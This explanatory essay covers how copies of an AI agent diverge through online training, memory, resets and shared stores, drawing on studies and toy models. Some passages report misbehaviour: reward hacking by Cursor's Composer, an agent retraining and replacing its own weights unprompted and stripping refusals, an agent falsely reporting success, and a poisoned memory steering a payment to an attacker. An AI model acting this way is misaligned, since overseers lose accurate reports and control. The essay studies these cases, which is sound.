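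In this example, 125 is the best shared value, because both sets of data pull equally hard. The result changes if A's orders pull twice as hard, perhaps because delays cost its department more. The value with the lowest average loss is then 150. If A now covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, repeated averaging settles at

$$w^*=\frac{(1-0.8^K)\,200+(1-0.9^K)\,50}{(1-0.8^K)+(1-0.9^K)}$$

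This gives the correct 150 if the copies average after every step, but about 137 if they average every ten steps and 125 if they average every fifty. With enough time alone, each copy nearly reaches its own best value even if its pull toward that value is weak, so the average no longer reflects how much each department needs speed. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) describes the general result for quadratic losses as the solution to a reweighted problem, where the weights depend on the local updates and the step size. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) shows that the error disappears when each copy takes only one step before averaging.

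For quadratic losses, *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) finds that this bias comes entirely from differences between the copies' data. More local steps make the weights settle sooner but increase the bias.

SCAFFOLD, the remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects each step a copy takes on its own. The copy estimates the difference between its own direction of training and the average direction, then adds that difference to its step. In the example with equal pulls, an accurate correction would move both A and B towards 125 from the start. They would stay together, but A would lose the knowledge that 200 suits its own department better.

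Averaging has other limits for an organisation. It leaves the copies' notes unchanged, so A and B would start the week with the same weights but different memories. It also can't remove drift that all the copies share. If every copy's customers reward unnecessary refunds, every copy will learn to give them, and the averaged model will give them too.

Real models also have much more complicated losses than these curves, and the midpoint between two good sets of weights may be worse than either. For example, an adapter with the factors 2 and 3 adds $2\times3=6$ to a weight, and an adapter with the factors −2 and −3 also adds 6. Averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, so the merged adapter adds nothing, even though both originals added 6. Engineers can avoid this particular problem by averaging the products.

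### Which systems learn from their users?

The clearest deployed examples train one model for everyone. Cursor, a coding tool, has an autocomplete model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

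$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. For each update, Cursor turned billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and used them to adjust all the model's weights. Engineers tested each new version for significant regressions before release. In a comparison on live users, edits by an updated Composer 1.5 remained in the code 2.28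 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent.

The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, the engineers discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

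The second case resembles the service agent's habit of giving refunds, except that new weights go to every user. This was common drift, and the engineers found it by tracking one measure over time. Small losses are harder to catch if each version is compared only with the one before. At one release every five hours, a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update could pass every check and still add up to more than 3 points in a week. Comparing each release with a saved early version would reveal the accumulated loss.

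Cursor's engineers were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Copies of the model would then begin to diverge, at least between customers, instead of all changing in the same way. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that goes further towards individual users. It connects OpenClaw agents to a server that trains their model while people use it. A second model uses the user's next message to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral.

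If the message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the earlier prompt and calculates what the model would probably have written with it. It then trains the model to give similar answers without the hint. The correction therefore changes the model's weights, whereas another system might have saved it in a memory file.

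In tests with simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Users had expressed these preferences, so learning them is not evidence of a new aim. Such training could make office agents A and B diverge if each employee had a separate server, but a single server for the whole department would give everyone the same updated weights.

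An agent may also start the training itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task and access to the weights of the model it ran on. The agent trained a modified version and replaced the original with it, although nobody had told it to train or replace anything. The new model then powered both the application and future instances of the agent. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent can remove learned refusals. If all the copies in a department load their weights from one place, a change like this by A would reach B the next time B started.

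## Would resets or selective correction undo the divergence?

Copies with identical weights become identical again if someone deletes everything else they have stored. Each copy then starts with its original instructions and an empty memory, so it is as likely to give any particular reply as it was on its first day. The wipe removes any habit, priority or aim that exists only in stored text, however long the copy has had it. If training has changed the weights, the reset must also restore an earlier version of them. But a wipe rarely reaches everything, and it destroys useful knowledge along with whatever went wrong.

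### What a wipe leaves behind

Suppose copy A has favoured Harlow for a year, and the manager deletes its memory and restores its original instructions. A then finds nine open orders with Harlow, a spreadsheet that lists Harlow first, and an email from Harlow's sales manager asking whether to send the usual. Copy B has also recorded in its notes that A is the one who deals with Harlow. A will probably order from Harlow again and soon record that in its new notes. To find out whether the surroundings are responsible, the manager could give the wiped copy similar orders in a workspace with no old files or correspondence.

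A reset can't remove some of these traces. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training an agent to operate phones. Restoring a whole phone takes several minutes, so the software usually returns to the home screen instead, and changes to files or the clipboard can carry over into the next task. Even a full restoration wouldn't undo a social media post. Similarly, wiping the memory of Ash, the OpenClaw agent that adopted an outsider's "constitution", would have removed Ash's link to the document. But the document would still have been online, and the other agent would still have had the link Ash sent it.

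Engineers also use the word "reset" for restarts that deliberately keep an agent's notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents ran unattended for tens of hours, and after a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files. This kind of reset clears the recent conversation but keeps whatever the agent saved, which could include a false belief or a new priority.

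### Tallam's partial reset

Tallam's experiment, which restored an agent's self-description but kept its memories, shows what a partial reset can miss. The original text told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited text told it to be concise and decisive. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a software fix after only a quick test. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the average scores.

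| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Gathered under the edited text | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Gathered under the edited text | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

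After the restoration, the agent was again reading an instruction to be careful, but its answers hardly became more careful. They kept 68 per cent of the shift in decisive style, 65 per cent of the shift in bias towards action, and 94 per cent of the shifts in thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

A simpler explanation than a lingering change of character is that the agent was doing what the user asked. The memories came from five messages in which the user asked for quick, confident answers. One asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness in a first response. After reading such notes, the agent might have answered briskly even if nobody had ever edited its self-description.

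Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same five messages under the original self-description. If that agent also scored 5.4 for decisive style, the edit would have contributed nothing to the remaining shift. If it scored close to 2, the edited text must have changed what the agent chose to store or how it worded its notes. The experiment was also too small for the exact percentages to mean much. It does show that restoring a standing-instruction file doesn't necessarily restore the old behaviour.

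### How often would a copy need a reset?

Regular wipes limit how much history a copy can build up. How far this narrows the gap between copies depends on how strongly their weights hold them in place. In the Pólya urn, where each phone call about a late order makes the next call more likely, suppose the weights supply equal numbers of starting balls, $a=b$. After $n$ late orders, the probability of phoning varies between copies with a standard deviation of

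$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4(2a+1)}}\times\sqrt{\frac{n}{2a+n}}$$

The first factor is the spread that the copies would eventually reach, and the second is the fraction of it that they have reached after $n$ orders. Wiping every copy's records after 20 late orders gives these results:

| $a=b$ | Spread without resets | Spread just before each reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.123 |
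| 50 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

Resets therefore help most where the copies were already fairly similar. To keep the spread below half its long-run value, a company has to wipe the records before $n$ reaches $2a/3$. That means wiping them every 33 orders when $a=b=50$. When $a=b=1$, the limit is less than one order, so no reset schedule could keep the spread that low.

Even with $a=b=1$, resets change how long a difference lasts. A copy that mostly phones before a reset is as likely to mostly email after it as to mostly phone. Over 1,000 late orders, the share of calls has a standard deviation across copies of 0.29 without resets and 0.04 with a reset every 20 orders. Different copies would still treat suppliers differently, but no copy could keep one accidental preference for a year. Frequent resets should therefore protect a company better against a lasting local aim than against inconsistent work.

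The urn also helps explain the appeal of Shulman's proposal to keep replacing software copies of a human brain with fresh copies from a saved state. The saved brain would already be that of a trained worker, so each restart would lose only the most recent experience. A company could imitate this by resetting its agents to a memory store it has built up and tested, instead of an empty one.

In the urn, the records in the saved store act as extra starting balls. Suppose the weights supply one ball of each colour and the saved store holds records of 49 calls and 49 emails. Every copy now starts from 50 and 50, so the spread before each reset falls from 0.275 to 0.020. If the company instead saves the store of one copy that happened to make 90 calls and send 8 emails, every copy will start with a 91 per cent chance of phoning. The copies will closely resemble one another, but they will all share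 a bias that arose by chance in one copy, which is common drift. A company should therefore compare the saved store with an unused copy before giving it to every copy.

### What a reset costs

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that kept their state from one research task to the next with agents that were reset each time and had to learn everything again. All five agents found good solutions sooner, on average, when they kept their state. The effect on the quality of the final solution varied widely by agent and type of task. Sonnet 4.6 improved so much that it nearly caught up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which had done best under resets. Wiping memory may therefore reduce a weaker model's performance more than a stronger one's.

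Old experience can also do harm once the world has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. Each agent succeeded at one task and then did a similar one. For some agents, the researchers changed a detail of the tool between the two tasks without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name wrote "attendees" again, although the tool's current description listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

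In another set of tests, the documentation left out something the agent needed to know, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Those with experience of the current version always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded only 23 per cent of the time. These figures give a rough rule for when a wipe is worthwhile. If $q$ is the chance that the tool has changed since the agent last used it, keeping the experience is better as long as

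$$100(1-q)+23q>63$$

which holds for $q$ below 0.48. An agent with such poor documentation should keep its experience unless a change is about as likely as not.

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 per cent. Keeping the experience then raises the expected success rate only if the chance of a change is below about 24 per cent at most, although this ignores the time an experienced agent saves. A purchasing department could therefore lose much less in a reset by writing down its suppliers' terms where a new copy can look them up. The main loss would be what the old copy knew and nobody had written down.

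The outdated calls count as a habit on the ladder of differences, because the agents repeated them when the right information was one search away. At most 6 per cent of the experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the result afterwards helped but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a checking step, the agents copied that step too, which removed most of the harm. A company might therefore fill its saved store with records of work that was carefully checked, so that every restored copy starts with those examples.

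A reset in the middle of a task is harder to evaluate. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which later steps build on earlier code. The researchers cleared the working environment once during each task and compared accuracy on the remaining steps with that of an uninterrupted run. Accuracy was higher with a reset where the uninterrupted run had done badly, and lower where it had done well. This fits the idea that a reset removes bad work as well as good. But the researchers sorted the tasks by the uninterrupted run's accuracy on those same steps. Luck will have lowered some of those scores and raised others, so a second run would tend to score closer to the average even if the reset had no effect.

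*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports on experiments by Romain Froger and co-authors in which sessions are never reset. They turned two standard collections of agent tasks into sequences in which conversation, files and earlier mistakes carried over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. Training on whole sequences improved their reliability, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. If that result holds up, a company could fix some of the problems of long sessions without wiping anything. But the experiments measure only how well one agent works, and two equally reliable agents can still have different priorities.

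### Correcting one memory

A more selective approach is to remove only the mistaken memory, but telling the agent to forget it often does nothing. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested such requests on several memory systems. A basic one had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as one more memory. On a score for successful forgetting, where higher is better, Mem0, a widely used system, got 8.5 with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. Two others got 16.1 and 17.9. A-MEM, which stores linked notes and revises old ones as new ones arrive, got 46.2 and 52.0 on two kinds of request. Requests that covered a whole topic or period were especially hard because the system had to find many separate entries. A manager who tells A to forget its preference for Harlow would be making that kind of request.

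Agents that write their own notes often add a correction without deleting the mistake. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined seven runs of agents playing puzzle games and found that their notes only grew. The agents could tolerate the contradictions because they could be resolved using a separate, complete log of the game. An office agent may have no such log. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that retrieve an old value and a new one together may average them, ask the user or pick the old one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that the Hermes agent kept outdated values after a revision in 27 to 47 per cent of audited cases.

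Overwriting the old value solves this problem but can erase the record of what came before. *When Does Memory Help?* recommends overwriting for facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. *PACMI* (2026) tested a system in which a language model rewrote memories in place, and the system correctly answered only 42 per cent of questions about earlier values. If A's note about Harlow changes from "late in August" to "reliable" and the old wording disappears, an auditor cannot find out when or why A changed its assessment.

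It is safer to keep the old entry but stop the agent from using it. *MEMOIR* (2026) does this by marking an outdated memory as retired. The software looks for pairs of entries that are similar in meaning but seem to conflict, then uses three prompts to have a model judge whether the newer entry replaces the older. It retires the older entry only if at least two of the three verdicts find that the newer one replaces it. If the two entries later turn out to be compatible, someone can restore the old one. PACMI also tracks where memories came from, so that a change to one can invalidate others that depend on it, such as a reflection based on a false report. Even so, outdated material reached the context at a rate of 0.34, compared with 0.47 for a system modelled on A-MEM.

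A link to the source helps only if the copy follows it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes that included a restriction which a newer record had withdrawn. The note looked the same whether or not the restriction still applied, so the agent could learn of the change only by checking the source. Xu and colleagues report that agents rarely checked that record when they could make two checks out of six, but did so 88.7 per cent of the time when they could make four. A copy that can make only a few checks is therefore likely to keep obeying a withdrawn restriction, even when its notes link to the correction.

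### Finding the memory responsible

All these methods assume that someone knows which memory to correct. If the company keeps every version of the store, it can search for the day the behaviour changed. Suppose A now approves almost everything itself, and the company has 90 daily versions of its memory. An engineer loads the day 45 version into a fresh copy and runs the test orders. If the copy behaves normally, the change came later, and the engineer tries a version halfway through the remaining days. Seven tests are enough to find the day. The engineer can then remove only that day's entries, whereas rolling back the whole store would also discard everything A learnt afterwards.

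*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the memories that influenced a single action, among those the agent retrieved for it. The software returns to the moment before the action and has a model rewrite one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the harmless facts. The agent then finishes the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. Differences in the next action, in security violations or in whether the task succeeds show how much that memory mattered. Because an agent's choices vary from run to run, the software repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote.

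An example from Pan and colleagues shows why reading the memories isn't enough. An agent booking a flight retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but led the agent to send the payment to an attacker. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevented the theft. Replaying the task for every memory is too slow for everyday use, so they train a second model on the replay results to estimate the risk before the agent acts.

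DriftGuard is mainly a defence against planted or misleading memories, and ordinary divergence may have no single cause. Suppose a copy in the urn model has recorded 80 calls and 20 emails, and its weights supply one ball of each colour. Its chance of phoning is $81/102$, or 79.4 per cent. Removing one call lowers that only to $80/101$, or 79.2 per cent, so a test that removes one memory at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. To bring the copy back to an even split, someone would have to remove 60 of the 80 calls. Testing combinations is possible but takes many more trials, since even five memories can be removed in 31 combinations. The search through daily versions has the same weakness when a copy changes a little every day, because no single day accounts for the divergence.

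### Checking memories before the agent stores them

It may be easier to stop a bad memory from entering the store than to find it later. The audit in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* also found that when agents stored a suggestion the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86 to 100 per cent of the time.

Lam and colleagues, who described the spicy food example, propose a framework called SSGM in which every change to long-term memory has to pass several controls. The software checks a new memory for consistency with what the agent already knows, limits who can read or write it, and gives less weight to old entries. The framework is a design without an experiment behind it. For ageing, Lam and colleagues use the formula

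$$w=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the last successful retrieval, $\eta$ sets how quickly a memory ages, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. The system deletes or archives an entry once $w$ falls below a threshold.

This rule could entrench a preference. Suppose $\eta=30$ days, $\kappa=1$ and the threshold is 0.1. The note "prefer Harlow", which A used yesterday, has a weight of 0.97. A note about Harlow's late delivery, which A last used 90 days ago, has a weight of 0.05 and is dropped. A renews the preference each time it acts on it, but loses the evidence against it. Measuring age from when someone last confirmed a memory, instead of when the agent last used it, would avoid this. A consistency check has a similar weakness if it compares new evidence with a store that is already biased.

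*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson against cases instead of against other memories. In its preliminary study, lessons that agents wrote freely after a task often helped with similar tasks but did harm in cases where they shouldn't apply. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. The method therefore adds each lesson temporarily and tries it on the kind of case it came from, on borderline cases, and on a selection of old cases. The agent keeps or refines the lesson only if the results support it.

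Such a test might have stopped A from turning one successful discount into "never accept a first offer", because an urgent order for a pump is an obvious borderline case and the rule would have delayed it. Requiring every copy to pass the same cases would also limit how far their rules could diverge. For working priorities, though, someone would first have to decide what counts as a good result, as with any other feedback.

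### Anchoring and consolidation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most impressive figures for preventing drift, but they come from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, and measured stability with an index of 12 quantities, such as how similar an agent's answers and choice of tools remain over time. A score of 1 means perfect stability. Without a remedy, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions.

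| Remedy | What it does | Final score | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Summarises the agent's history every 50 turns | 0.81 | 51.9% |
| Routing | Sends work to stable agents and resets drifting ones | 0.84 | 63.0% |
| Anchoring | Adds examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt | 0.86 | 70.4% |
| All three | | 0.89 | 81.5% |

The results depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents drift and how they respond to each remedy. The results are a reason to test the remedies on real agents, but they can't show how well any of them would work.

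Tests of consolidation with real models are much less encouraging. *BioMem* (2026) examined memories that A-MEM had built and revised for six biomedical tasks. In one task, about 10 per cent of the memories that A-MEM had never rewritten contained information that the original records did not support, compared with 80 per cent of those it had rewritten at least five times. Part of this difference may arise because difficult cases are rewritten more often, and the problem hardly appeared in two other tasks. Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty* provides stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 received correct solutions to a series of ARC puzzles and repeatedly rewrote them into lessons. It then failed on 54 per cent of the puzzles that it had previously solved without memory.

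Zhang also found that the same experiences produced different memories when the agent consolidated them on a different schedule. Two copies with identical histories could therefore diverge just because one consolidates its notes nightly and the other weekly. An agent that kept or deleted its raw records without summarising them did at least as well as every consolidating agent in the study. The accompanying paper, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), recommends keeping the raw records as evidence and not consolidating after every interaction. Claude's correction of its *Pokémon* note depended on the original log, which is consistent with this advice.

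Anchoring has a different problem. Rath takes the examples from each agent's baseline period, its first 20 interactions, and measures stability against the same period. An agent could score perfectly by repeating whatever it happened to do at the start. In the urn with $a=b=1$, the copies have reached 95 per cent of their long-run spread after 20 orders. If the company anchored A to its early phone calls and B to its early emails, it would make both copies more stable but would also make the difference between them more permanent. Giving every copy the same examples, chosen before any of them started work, would pull A and B towards the same behaviour.

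## Would a shared memory keep the copies together?

A company could also give all its copies the same memory. If A records that Harlow delivers late in August, B has the note too. That should remove many of the differences that come from separate records, although two copies can still read different parts of the memory, or read it at different times. Sharing also lets a chance event in one copy's work influence all the others.

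### Four ways to share

A purchasing department with many copies could arrange their memories in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | How it works | What can still differ between copies |
|---|---|---|
| One common store | Every copy reads and writes the same records | Which entries a copy retrieves, and which version it sees |
| Common store plus private notes | Copies share some records and keep others to themselves | The same, plus everything in the private notes |
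| Read-only store | People maintain the records, and copies only read them | Which entries a copy retrieves |
| Private stores merged at intervals | Copies keep their own records, which software combines every Sunday, say | Everything they have written since the last merge |

Products already allow such combinations. According to i-SCOOP, a single Claude session can attach up to eight memory stores, some of them read-only. *CoMem* (2026) describes a system in which each agent saves its insights privately and useful ones move to a collective store. The system deletes private entries that go unused for too long.

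Copies with different roles read different parts of a shared memory store. If A handles urgent repairs and B buys stationery, A's searches about pumps and B's searches about paper will retrieve different entries. A might read fifty notes about paying extra for speed that B never sees. Even copies with the same task may open different files.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) found in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* that timing matters too. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store intermediate results, without telling them that other agents existed. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation and needed the other's number to finish it. With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a separately built version. With private stores, both got it right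 in none of the runs in either version.

That contrast is unsurprising, because neither agent had another way to get the missing number. A change to the instructions is more informative. The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically looked at the store only once, before anyone had written to it. The number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50.

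Copies can also overwrite each other's work. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their answers under the same name, so one agent's answer, 77, replaced the other's, 52. The agent that had written 52 read back 77, decided it was wrong and submitted 52. A purchasing agent that reads the wrong payment terms for Harlow may have no way to check them. Claude's memory stores can reject an update if the entry has changed since the agent read it, but that doesn't show which version is right. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists other failures of shared stores, including outdated entries that spread, contradictions that persist, and lost records of where a memory came from.

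### The urn with one record for everyone

The Pólya urn shows what sharing does to chance differences. Take 100 copies with $a=b=50$. If each keeps its own record, its long-run share of phone calls has the same standard deviation as before, about 0.05, or a variance of $1/404$. The copies' accidents are independent, so the average over all of them has a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{404}}\approx0.005$$

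The copies differ, but the department as a whole stays very close to an even split.

If the copies use one pooled record, they all have the same probability of phoning at any moment, so they no longer diverge from one another. But this shared probability settles at a value that varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.05, and there are no other records to cancel the error. On average, each copy strays as far from one half as it did with its own record, and all 100 now stray in the same direction by the same amount.

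The common record also grows a hundred times faster than a single copy's own record would. Once each copy has handled one late order, the common record holds 100 entries and already has as much influence as the weights. The standard deviation of the shared probability is then 0.035, which a copy with its own record would reach only after 100 late orders.

Mixed arrangements do better in this model. Suppose copies use a common record for a random half of their late orders and a private one for the rest, and save each result in the record they used. Both the spread between copies and the movement of their average are then about 0.025. Alternatively, suppose they work privately and combine all their records after every 20 orders each:

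| Arrangement | Spread between copies | Movement of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| One pooled record | 0 | 0.050 |
| Half pooled, half private | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Private, merged every 20 orders | 0.020 before the first merge, then 0.001 or less | 0.015 |

Merging works well because the copies make their first 2,000 choices before any reads another's record, so many early accidents cancel out before they can spread. After the first merge, a copy's next 20 records have little effect because it already has thousands.

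If the copies shared a read-only store of balanced records and kept no notes of their own, they would not drift apart or shift as a group, but they would also learn nothing from their work. An unbalanced store would bias them all, just as resetting them to one copy's records would.

This assumes that the copies' accidents are independent. If every copy faces the same pressure, such as customers who reward unnecessary refunds, a common store only speeds up the change. In the earlier example, a copy had a 1 in 60 chance per round of discovering that refunds earn high ratings. Among 100 copies, the chance that at least one discovers it in the first round is $1-(59/60)^{100}$, or 81 per cent. With a common store, the others could read about it in the second round.

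### What happened in the AI Village

In May 2026, the organisers of the AI Village asked its agents to spend a day improving their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how the agents built archives outside their own memory files and agreed on a common format for listing what each archive held. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that found at least 118 items in ten archives. The agents could then find one another's notes while each kept its own way of organising them. This arrangement resembles a common store plus private notes.

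The agents also settled on nearly the same design: a short note, read at the start of each session, that pointed to a larger archive. The account calls this independent convergence, but the agents had all received a message recommending that they research the best current methods, and they could read one another's chat. An AI model wrote the account, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.

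Listing something in an index doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. One agent sent duplicate feedback even though its own memory contained a rule that should have stopped it. Kozobarich saw the same problem in the Village's collective records. The agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't show them to any newcomers, and they documented lessons that they later had to learn again. Some of their differences would therefore have survived even with a perfect shared archive.

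Notes that agents do read can mislead them. GPT-5.4, one of the Village's agents, wrote that an outdated note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". Before the false claim about the charity grew, the agents had saved the charity's supposed approval in memory as something to mention in all future outreach. In another case, the agents voted Claude Code out of a game after a technical failure. A human organiser confirmed that the failure was real, but one agent later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any agent that relies on this note will believe the accusation, because the note leaves out the organiser's confirmation.

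The Village's agents are not unusually gullible. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested took on false memories from group discussion. They did so most readily on ambiguous or specialised subjects, and a supplier's trustworthiness is one such subject.

### The case for pooling

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees pooled experience as one of the main advantages AI companies will have. A human chief executive sees only filtered reports of what employees learn, but a central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies took part in. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. The central AI might absorb the experience through written summaries or changes to its weights and then pass it on to new copies,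 whereas a human company has to teach each new employee, often for years.

Patel also argued, as quoted in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that combining what copies learn on the job throughout the economy could produce an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms.

In his essay, he also warns that a very large firm may lose touch with its market unless its internal planning has an outside check, such as profit and loss. If a firm's copies all learn from one record, they would be especially likely to drift together in this way. In August 2026, Patel predicted that continual learning would make AI minds more diverse. Both predictions could come true if copies learn separately and merge only part of what they know.

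Pooling memories works best for plain facts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment with a software project that had two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, but nothing in the code showed which. Without a record of the decision, later sessions repeated the mistake of using the unapproved module in all five trials. With the record, they made it in none. The result was the same for a strong model and a weak one, since greater ability doesn't help an agent recover a decision that isn't recorded where it can find it.

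### Shared and private memory compared

For work that requires more judgement, controlled comparisons give mixed results. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, gave teams running on Qwen3-32B a series of 100 programming tasks. The score combines the quality of a team's work and its communication. *XferAgent* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions for general-purpose assistants. The rows of the table use different scales, so their scores are not comparable.

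| Test | Private memory only | Shared memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, long-run score | 49.43 | 48.62 | 46.92 |
| XferAgent, per cent correct | 46.84 | 50.83 | 52.16 |

Wu and colleagues' combined arrangement kept each agent's task history private and shared the general procedures drawn from those histories. Teams using it did worse than teams with no memory, which scored 48.01. The researchers suggest that a lesson from debugging can mislead an agent whose job is planning, but they didn't test this explanation, and the differences are small.

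In the XferAgent test, adding shared memory to private memory produced 16 more correct answers, while adding private memory to shared memory produced only 4 more. Lessons from general questions are useful to any agent, whereas the programming agents had different roles, which may explain the opposite results. If so, pooling memory should help copies that all do the same purchasing work more than it helps a team of specialists.

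*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (Hao, Long and Zhao, 2026) reports the most favourable results for private memory. Its system, which gives each agent its own memory, had the best average accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of model and team design. It beat the strongest shared memory by an average of 8.6 per cent. The advantage was larger in teams that decided for themselves how to divide the work. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that shared memory makes agents too alike, but they measured accuracy, not how alike the agents were.

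The private memory also differed from the shared ones in that it could generate new strategies instead of reusing old ones, and it recorded which agent had done what. The new strategies explain only a little of its advantage in one set-up. There, the full system scored 76.2 on reasoning questions, a version that relied on past experience scored 74.3, and the best shared memory scored 62.2. The richer records may explain some of the rest.

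None of these comparisons measured how far agents diverged with shared or private memories. Kong and colleagues found that separate conversations by GPT-4-mini became more alike when the agents lost their searchable memory. This fits the idea that separate records help keep groups different, but the study did not test giving every conversation the same record.

### One agent for everyone

A company could go beyond sharing a memory and have one agent do all the work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams that had one agent per user. The users had different requests but drew on the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table shows how well the group did, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, when the separate agents could send messages.

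| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

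The study did not isolate the effect of memory. The single agent had every request in one context, but it also made all the decisions and had nobody to negotiate with. Its advantage could come from any of these differences.

The clinic results suggest that a shared record can partly replace conversation. The agents could all read and write patient notes. For four of the five models, agents that had these notes but couldn't send messages did at least as well as agents that had both. Opus 5 did better without messages, at 81.0 per cent against 69.5 with them.

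Yet having the information was often not enough. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, in 80 per cent of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed, at least one of its agents eventually had all the facts about urgency. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With no change to the team's memory, its success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent's.

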